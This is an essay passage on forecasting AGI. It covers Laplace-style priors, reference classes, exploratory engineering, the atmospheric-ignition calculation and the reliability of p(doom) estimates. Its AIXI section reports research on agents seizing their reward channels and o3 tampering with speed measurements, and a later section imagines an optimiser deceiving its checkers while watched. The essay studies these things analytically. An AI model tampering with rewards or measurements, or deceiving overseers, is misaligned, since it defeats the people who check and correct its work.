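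363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave.

The calculation also weakens a popular sceptical argument, that AGI must be a long way off because decades of attempts have failed. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. If someone started at 1/300, the same 64 years cut it only to 1/364, because a person who expected a hard problem learns little from the lack of a solution. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief someone would have held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

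### From 4% to 8%

Counting research or computing power instead of years raises the estimate. Davidson put the growth in AI research at about 11% a year, against about 4% for American research as a whole, so more 1% increases fit into each year than in a typical field. Computing power was growing faster still. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
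|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures in the bottom row are high partly because Davidson gave half the weight in the central and high cases to a late start, which leaves most of the failures out of the count.

He then combined the three definitions, in the central case giving each a weight of 30% and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He adjusted these weights according to how well each option had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. To illustrate the adjustment, suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is about 12% on the first assumption, 61% on the second and 94% on the third, so by 2020 their weights should be about 7%, 36% and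 56%.

The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious choices for nearly all the inputs at once lowered these figures to 1% and 5%, and bold choices raised them to 18% and 35%. Davidson acknowledges that he set the initial weights by intuition, and he expects other people using the same method to get different answers.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson uses four reference classes, which are sets of past cases to compare with a new one. If projects like AGI usually take about a century, that limits how easy or hard we can reasonably suppose AGI to be.

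The group of technologies he considers most relevant consists of ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. But all 11 succeeded, so the list doesn't show how many similar efforts failed. To allow for this, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimist who expected a 50% chance within 50 years would choose 1/50.

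Another class consists of developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two and derives an upper limit of about 1/130, since AGI in particular must be less likely than a transformation of any kind. Two cases are very few, and he acknowledges that nothing so far may have matched the impact of AGI.

The best data concern famous mathematical conjectures, while the cases most like AGI have poor data. The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considers this the least informative of the four cases because proving a theorem doesn't seem much like building AGI.

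His remaining class is a check on the others. If a method gives AGI a decent chance of arriving soon, it should also give sensible answers for other technologies that scientists are trying to build. A reader commenting on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum announcement of Davidson's work, suggested trying it on mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson had a similar worry. If scientists in 2020 were working on ten transformative technologies, he expected fewer than one to succeed every twenty years, so he capped the first-trial probability at about 1/100.

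These comparisons fix the number only loosely. Davidson favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which in the calendar-year model gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036, and he says one could reasonably be off by a further factor of three in either direction. Words such as "ambitious" and "serious" also leave it unclear which projects belong in a class. His reviewers proposed others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. That list is discouraging, although people have since reached the moon.

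The model's input, the first-trial probability, is also easy to confuse with its output, the probability of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his probability for the whole period to 2036 in the calendar-year case. If the chance of success in the first year were 4%, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be about 15%.

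### Was there ever a first trial?

Some readers reject the whole approach. One, commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the forum copy of Epoch AI's guide, argues that "first trial" has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability. The same reader objects to assuming a constant chance of success, on the grounds that the earliest attempts at an invention have practically no chance and success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites exist.

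Another commenter answers with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and each was no more likely to work than the one before, which matches the model's assumption. The critic replies that Edison's search came at the end of a much longer history. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric bulb. Humphry Davy had made a short-lived one by the early nineteenth century, and dozens of designs worked before Edison found one cheap and durable enough to sell widely.

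Davidson doesn't need trials to be real events, though the critic is right about light bulbs. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance that AGI would arrive within the first hundred years of research. That claim is clear even if nobody can identify a trial, and Davidson chose his number by thinking about periods of 50 and 100 years.

The objection to assuming a constant chance of success is harder to answer. Davidson tried a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order, which makes success in the early years practically impossible. When he gave it the same chance of success within a hundred years as the simple model, the two models' yearly chances were within a factor of two after about half a century. They were this close because the ten-step model doesn't specify how many steps remain in 2020, and there might be only one.

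If we know what remains to be discovered, the estimate can change a lot. Suppose that AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, and that people had sought both since 1956 and made neither by 2020. If Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting both is 4%, and with three missing breakthroughs it is 0.8%. Breakthroughs in AI are rarely this independent, since faster computers or a better training method can help with several problems at once. Still, the size of the change is a good reason to look at what is missing, which Davidson deliberately did not do.

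### Evidence the model leaves out

Davidson asks what someone could reasonably have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had received only a yearly note on the resources devoted to AI and whether AGI had arrived. They would never have seen a chatbot or heard a researcher's opinion of one. The 8% was a starting point as of the end of 2020, and anyone estimating the probability today has to take at least three more things into account.

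The time that has passed without AGI is the easiest evidence to add. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simplest case, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, and ten years will remain before the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. This figure falls every year that AGI does not arrive, however much AI improves.

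The estimates in the bottom row of the table also rise with spending on computing power, because more spending means more trials. Davidson assumed that the most anyone would spend on computing power for a single system by 2036 was $100 million in his conservative case and $1 billion in his central case. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the conservative assumption was already out of date 13 years before 2036.

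The current abilities of AI systems probably matter most. In 2021 Davidson thought that AGI within a few years was less likely because AI was nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. That evidence is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks the company gives them. The speed of this change is some evidence that the remaining gap could close by 2036.

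A 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 37. By Bayes' rule, to raise that probability to 50%, we would have to think recent progress was about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. A ratio of five would raise it to 12%. Expert surveys could also move the estimate, and Davidson noted that those available in 2021 gave higher probabilities than his model. But the experts have been watching the same progress, so their answers are not independent evidence.

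### The outside view and the inside view

Davidson describes his method as an outside view, a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The first guess was an inside view, based on the details of the case and the plan for completing it. The figures for similar teams gave the outside view, which leaves out those details and is based on what usually happens.

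Open Philanthropy also had one of its own researchers, Ajeya Cotra, estimate how much computing power it might take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford it. She based the computing estimate on comparisons with the human brain. A commenter in the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's report had a median of about 30 years and that Davidson's implied a significantly longer wait.

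The outside view accounts for illnesses, quarrels and dead ends because the record of past projects already includes them. People who imagine each step of a plan tend to leave them out. Forecasters who start from base rates have also done well on questions about the next few months or years. But the outside view ignores some information, sometimes the best available. Davidson remarks that nobody should use his model to predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple has already announced the date. He also thinks the model is less useful wherever we can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate, as people long did with the number of transistors on a chip. The value of an outside view for AGI therefore depends on how far we trust our measurements of progress.

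### Choosing between comparisons

The outside view also requires choosing a class of similar cases, and AGI resembles many things. The choice matters even more for predicting what AGI will do than for predicting when it will arrive.

If we think of AGI as another new technology, we will expect its effects to be slow. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and most inventions change much less than electricity did. If we compare AGI to the industrial revolution, we will expect the whole economy to speed up. World output took centuries to double before industrialisation, but only a few decades in the twentieth century. A third comparison is with the arrival of a new, more intelligent species. When humans reached Australia and the Americas, most of the largest animals there died out, and hunting probably contributed.

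AGI would be a new technology, could transform production as industry did, and might be more intelligent than we are, so each of these comparisons has some basis. People can keep proposing reference classes indefinitely and cite history in support of each one. As with the cubes, the description we choose determines the starting probability.

We can learn more from past cases by asking which features produced their outcomes and whether AGI would share them. Electric motors spread slowly partly because owners had to rebuild their factories. An AGI that did office work could run on computers that firms already have, so that cause of delay would be weaker, though customers and regulators might still be slow to trust it. Animals such as mammoths lost out to humans because humans were more capable and pursued their own ends. An AGI might be more capable than humans without pursuing its own ends,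 and humans would have a say in its design, which the animals never had in ours. Reasoning about causes in this way brings back part of the inside view.

The number of cases matters too. There have been thousands of new technologies, perhaps two or three economic transformations and, on most counts, one species that learned to build cities. Under Laplace's rule, a single case that went badly for other species raises the probability of a bad outcome from 1/2 to only 2/3. A case of doubtful relevance should raise it even less.

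In a 2021 forum post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, objected to how people used the phrase in arguments about AI. He pointed out that it had once meant comparing a case with a reference class, but that people were now also using it for extrapolating trends, drawing analogies, deferring to experts, correcting for their own biases and dismissing claims that sounded strange. The research in favour of reference classes doesn't support all of these methods, though the shared name makes it seem to. Kokotajlo advised people to stop using the phrase and say which method they meant.

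The advice is useful even for work as careful as Davidson's. He admits that he stretches the term slightly. His 11 technologies are a reference class in the original sense, but his forecast of computing power extrapolates a trend, and he chose the weights for the three kinds of trial by his own judgment. A critic could accept the technologies and still object to the forecast or the weights. Similarly, someone who says that, on the outside view, AGI will change the economy slowly may be relying on how long a dozen earlier inventions took to spread. We can then examine those inventions and ask what slowed them down. But if the person only feels that rapid change would be strange, we have no record to examine, and the industrial revolution would have seemed strange too.

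## What theory and existing examples show about machines not yet built

Theory and existing examples can provide evidence about a machine that nobody has built, as can the record of past inventions. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, used the laws of motion and some chemistry to work out that a rocket could reach space, 41 years before one did. He did so without testing such a rocket or counting how often similar projects had succeeded. People who reason about AGI also use physical law, along with mathematical models of intelligent agents, the example of the human brain, and tests of existing AI systems.

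### What physical law permits

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards, and Tsiolkovsky's equation relates the speed it can reach to how much of it is fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 km/s, ignoring air resistance and some other losses. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket has to start with about 13 times its final mass, which is difficult but conceivable. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 km/s, so the starting mass would have to be about 73,000 times the final mass. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts that Tsiolkovsky concluded liquid fuels would be good enough but gunpowder would not. Chemists later made solid fuels far better than gunpowder, and rockets burning them have put satellites into orbit, so the calculation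 ruled out gunpowder but not solid fuel in general.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, named this kind of work exploratory engineering. It studies "the timeless implications of known physical law", a phrase the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler compares it to the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design in a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). But while an ordinary designer wants something a factory can make soon, an exploratory engineer only wants to show that future engineers could do at least this much. A clumsy design with generous margins is enough to show this, and the conclusion still holds if somebody later finds a better design.

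Someone can argue correctly that a machine is possible and still be wrong about its design. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world from three stations about 36,000 km above the equator, where an orbit takes a day and a satellite stays over the same spot. The first satellite in such an orbit went up 19 years later. Clarke had expected crews to live on the stations, but communications satellites have no crews.

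Theory can also establish what a machine can never do. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Alan Turing, who described the abilities and limits of computers in the 1930s, before engineers knew how to build them. Suppose a program could always tell whether any given program would eventually stop. We could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program can't exist. An AGI running on an ordinary computer would have the same limit, however capable it was.

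Muehlhauser and Hibbard also mention quantum computers, which researchers wrote algorithms for long before they had machines to run them on. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption methods. The American standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024, although nobody had yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the old ones. NIST acted without knowing when one would be built, because the mathematics was solid and changing the world's encryption takes years.

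Exploratory engineering needs a mature theory to work from. In the essay *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo excludes wormholes because the physics behind them is too new, and dramatic breakthroughs in weather forecasting because they would need new science, not just better engineering. AGI is an awkward case because the theory of computation is mature, but no theory of general intelligence is equally established.

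People can underestimate practical difficulties even when the physics is mature. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones objects that Drexler's molecular machines are scaled-down versions of ordinary machinery. At that scale, surfaces stick together strongly and random molecular motion jostles every part. Jones thinks the machines' promoters seriously underestimate the problems this would cause, and he adds that they disagree about how to develop the machines from present technology.

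### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb used physical law to rule out a catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller warned colleagues that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. This would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, and the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test.

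The fire can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, so any value above 1 meant the reaction would die out.

To estimate the energy gains, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Nobody had measured this, so they deliberately overestimated the gains. They assumed that nuclei moving fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they collided, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most dangerous reaction they considered. For slower nuclei, they did the calculation twice, once with the same assumption and once allowing for the repulsion. The energy losses were better understood. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent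 to them.

The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's lowest safety factor as about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the few million degrees to which Wiescher and Langanke say bombs heat the air.

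The size of the heated region gave a further margin of safety. Unless the bomb heated a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, the fast particles from each fusion would escape the hot region before passing on their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, whereas the bomb in the first test fissioned about one kilogram.

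Hydrogen bombs, up to a thousand times more powerful than fission bombs, gave physicists reason to ask again whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. An accelerator built at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s let them measure the fusion of nitrogen directly, and Wiescher and Langanke report that it was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The group had deliberately guessed high, so the measurement strengthened its conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

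The calculation doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. The 1946 report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way and asked for further work. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) finds nothing in the report to derive a risk figure from. The often-repeated three-in-a-million chance comes from a 1959 magazine article about the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe was describing what the physics implied, which is separate from how likely such a calculation is to contain a mistake.

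Nobody can yet do a calculation like this for AGI. Teller's group knew that the fire would spread only if it produced energy faster than it lost it, and they could put an upper limit on the gains and estimate the losses. No known quantity determines in the same way whether an AGI would escape human control.

### Mathematical models of an agent

A researcher without a general theory of intelligence can still define an ideal agent precisely and prove what it would do. Muehlhauser and Hibbard propose this as a version of exploratory engineering for AI, though they admit that it stretches Drexler's idea. They start from AIXI, a model devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

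AIXI receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions. It considers every universe that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a universe whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward over all the universes that remain.

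This doesn't give a general answer to where priors come from, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, much as the answer about the factory's cubes depended on whether we measured length or volume. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI do almost anything, including doing nothing. AIXI can start by assigning such a high probability to disaster if it behaves differently that it never tries anything else, and so never learns whether disaster would follow.

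AIXI also needs infinite computing power. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore rely on finite versions, one of which has played Pac-Man, and say their results don't depend on infinite computation.

The best-known of these results comes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who in 2011 asked what such an agent would do if it could control its own inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns it an average of 0.6 points of reward per step. It could instead spend 100 steps earning nothing while it takes over the channel that delivers its rewards, and then give itself 1 point per step. Over 1,000 steps, honest work earns 600 points and the takeover earns 900. An agent that maximises reward will choose the takeover as long as it has more than 250 steps left. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to experiments in which rats, instead of eating, kept pressing a lever that stimulated the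 reward circuitry in their brains.

The model helped researchers find possible remedies as well as a problem. Ring and Orseau found that some other kinds of agent would resist faking their own signals, including one that seeks knowledge, since it learns nothing from signals it produces itself. In 2012 Hibbard described an agent that has some prior knowledge of its environment and a goal that refers to its internal model of the world instead of an incoming reward. Such an agent would achieve nothing by faking the reward. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism, and he proposed agents that would learn what people value.

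The theorem may not apply to real systems, because it is about an agent that chooses actions to maximise reward, and training a neural network with rewards doesn't necessarily produce one. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever ways of thinking came before it, so a trained system might end up with the tasks themselves as its goal, or with no particular goal. On this view, it could understand how to seize its reward channel and have no motivation to do so.

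Some existing systems behave somewhat like the model. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the speed measurement. This shows that trained systems can use reward-seeking tricks, but not that o3 has reward as its goal. It may just have learned during training that such tricks work. The theorem is still useful to designers, who can avoid building the kind of agent it describes or keep the reward channel out of the agent's reach. But it can't show how many future systems will be of that kind.

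### The brain and evolution

The human brain is an existence proof for general intelligence. It shows that the laws of physics allow an object that weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts to be generally intelligent. To conclude that a computer could be too, we also have to assume that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain produces general intelligence. Most AI researchers accept this assumption, though some philosophers don't.

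Existing examples are a poor guide to when a machine will be built. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but engineers started work on fusion power in the 1950s, and seventy years later there was still no commercial fusion power station.

The history of the brain seems to support a stronger claim, made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence, perhaps before long. Their argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or planning anything, and engineers can do both. At worst, engineers could copy evolution by running a huge simulation of it and selecting for intelligence.

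In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this argument. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in a million billion. If the universe is large enough, observers will exist either way, and all of them will look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. We would therefore see the same thing under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If the second theory is true, an engineer who simulated one planet's whole history would almost certainly get no intelligence from it, and might have to repeat the simulation a million billion times.

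How far this undermines the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, which gives the ratio of about 1. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories with more observers, which would strongly favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily.

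Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. Observers can exist if only one lineage becomes intelligent, yet octopuses can solve puzzles and crows can make tools. Our last common ancestor with the octopus probably lived more than 550 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, so a good deal of intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. This makes it less likely that the steps to that level of intelligence were wildly improbable. But it isn't evidence about the steps before the lineages split, or about the last ones, since only humans developed science.

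Timing is another clue to how many hard steps the evolution of intelligence required. The physicist Brandon Carter considered a planet where intelligence requires several steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, and the average time left after the last step equals that period divided by one more than the number of steps. If the Earth is habitable for about 5 billion years in total and has about 1 billion left, that suggests around four such steps. The roughly 600 million years since nervous systems first appeared would have room for only about one of them. This is a rough limit on the number of very hard steps, and it doesn't show how hard each was.

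Even if evolution had no unusual luck on Earth, copying it would take a huge amount of computing power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The largest AI data centres manage perhaps 10²¹. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting for intelligence directly, which evolution did not do, but nobody knows by how much. The range is useful mainly as a rough upper limit, since other ways to build AGI may need far less computation.

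### Present AI systems as samples

In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano suggested working on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with methods much like those already known, without any deep new idea about how intelligence works. He thought that large neural networks, combined with reinforcement learning and similar techniques, might be enough. He adopted this as a working assumption for practical reasons. AGI built this way might come soon, leaving little time to prepare, and researchers could start working on its safety at once because they already had the basic techniques. If they found that nobody could make such systems safe, that would also be useful to know, because it would give developers a reason to coordinate.

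Christiano's own work shows that a method developed on a simple system can carry over to far more capable ones. In 2017 he and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. About 900 comparisons were enough. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train language models to follow instructions. The method worked in both cases because people could judge the results, so it is less certain to work when a system's work is too difficult for them to check.

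The assumption has held up well so far, since today's leading models are still neural networks and reinforcement learning is a large part of their training. It is unclear, though, what counts as a deep new idea. The transformer design appeared a year after Christiano's proposal, and his approach still applied. Deciding how capable to assume AGI will be includes judging whether the present approach will continue all the way to AGI.

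Statistics also limits what tests of present systems can show. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such mistakes on tasks of that kind is below about 0.3%, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. But this bound applies only to that model on those tasks. Extending it to a future system requires assuming that the two are alike in the relevant way, since the future system is not a random draw from the models that exist now. A single bad result carries over more easily, because it proves that a system built by such methods can behave badly.

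In a series of essays in 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that present systems are a good starting point for predicting future ones but lack abilities that appear only with scale. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it specifically to do this. He recommended comparing future systems with humans and ideal optimisers as well.

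Suppose we want to know whether a future AI would deceive the people who check its work. Tests on current models show whether they do so now, and under what conditions. Humans are evidence that a capable agent can keep up a deception for months if it has something to gain. An ideal optimiser rewarded for approval would say whatever won approval, true or false, and would behave well as long as it was watched. This thought experiment identifies a danger that perhaps nobody has observed yet, but not when it would appear. Steinhardt considered thought experiments generally good at raising such large considerations and bad at the specifics.

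The comparison with humans has held up well since then. Steinhardt expected later AI systems to acquire skills that people were good at and AI was bad at, including using tools such as software and pursuing plans over months. Models now use software routinely, and Fable 5.2 kept a project going for eight days. But he had no rule for how much weight to give each comparison, and none of the comparisons shows when a skill will arrive.

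### From possibility to dates

Hanson thinks little in Drexler's technical work is likely to be very wrong, but he argues that we can infer almost nothing from what physical law allows about how soon people will do it. The same limits are compatible with steady progress for centuries and with progress that slows to a tenth of its present rate. Hanson guessed that engineers had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and so had one to three centuries to go. By simple proportion, his figures give about 60 to 240 years. Both ranges depend on a guess about the past rate of progress, which can't be derived from Drexler's physics.

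Forecasts for AGI are similarly unstable, unlike Tsiolkovsky's equation, which gives the same answer now as it did in 1903. Sarma and colleagues note that experts' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about dates.

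Epoch AI wants more people to work on the gap between what theory shows and what existing examples show. Some writers expect near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after AI takes over AI research. Epoch AI points out that these writers have thought hard about how capable the AIs would be but very little about how difficult the technologies are to build. It proposes defining one technology exactly, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. Researchers could then vary the assumptions to see how the estimate changes. Epoch AI found only one public example, a study by Damon Binder of how an economy with plentiful robot labour would produce energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that it could double in size within weeks.

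Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to show how well analysis of machines not yet built can work. It admits that it hand-picked these examples, and nobody has collected the cases where such analysis failed.

Epoch AI's method can also support some conclusions about systems too intelligent for anyone to model. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could as well. But if the expert-level AIs would need fifty years, smarter ones might still find a quicker way, unless the delay comes from something intelligence can't speed up, such as waiting for a probe to reach another star.

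## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

In 1946, physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but they did not put a probability on it. People who discuss AGI often quote a probability of catastrophe without any comparable calculation. Many AI researchers have a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will wipe out humanity or do something nearly as bad. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reports that these figures range from 0% to 99%. It also reports that Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against causes such as global health and farm animal welfare when deciding what to fund.

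Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI, though they don't object to academics producing them or companies using them. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify this to those who lose out, such as companies that would gain from publishing their models openly, and an expert's hunch of 10% is a poor justification. They consider three ways to support a probability and find that each fails for extinction caused by AI.

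### Induction, deduction and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different reference class, meaning a different set of drivers, might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

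A forecaster can also use a reliable model to deduce the probability of an event nobody has ever observed. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and because they know how frequency falls with size, they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a model of these as reliable as the physics of asteroids. Estimates based on the human brain, such as Cotra's, cover only the computing power AGI would need, not whether people could control it.

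That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain a number may still deserve trust if their earlier forecasts were accurate, so Narayanan and Kapoor then ask whether a track record could show who is right about very small risks.

In one thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million. F and G forecast different events, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Giving F a 95% chance of getting the better score takes about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened) and about a trillion with the Brier score (which is based on squared errors). So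 many are needed because luck has a large effect on both scores, while F and G would disagree about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. If ε is G's lowest forecast, the number required grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

The figures are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both alike, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with the logarithmic score. If all the events have a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because roughly five will happen when G's forecasts imply ten. That test would be demanding but feasible, though it still wouldn't show whom to trust about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections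 probably doesn't carry over to alien landings.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether a risk is 1% or one in a million and gives each possibility equal weight. She will expect the best score if she reports the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. But her beliefs do imply a probability of about 0.5%, so her estimate is inflated only if the 1% deserved less weight.

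### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of somebody's confidence, so they can give one to an event without precedent. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's confidence by the bets they would accept, and most decisions resemble bets. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the government cares only about expected cost and refuses, it is acting as though the chance of the catastrophe is below 0.1%.

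Narayanan and Kapoor also face a version of this problem when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

The reply shows that people can't avoid acting as though they had a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability has any support. Their actions may not even imply a specific number. The government's refusal sets only an upper limit, which depends on how bad officials think the catastrophe would be. If they put the cost at $100 trillion, the same refusal implies a chance below 0.001%.

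The Cosmos Institute objects that no outcome could prove a probability of doom wrong. If someone gives doom a 30% chance, both doom and survival are consistent with that estimate. This is true of any single probability, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather forecasters are accountable because they make hundreds of forecasts, and we can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they say 30%. Nobody can build a record like that for human extinction.

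### What forecasters gain by using numbers

Forecasters answer that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in words that are harder to check. When 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases such as "probable" and "little chance", their answers varied widely.

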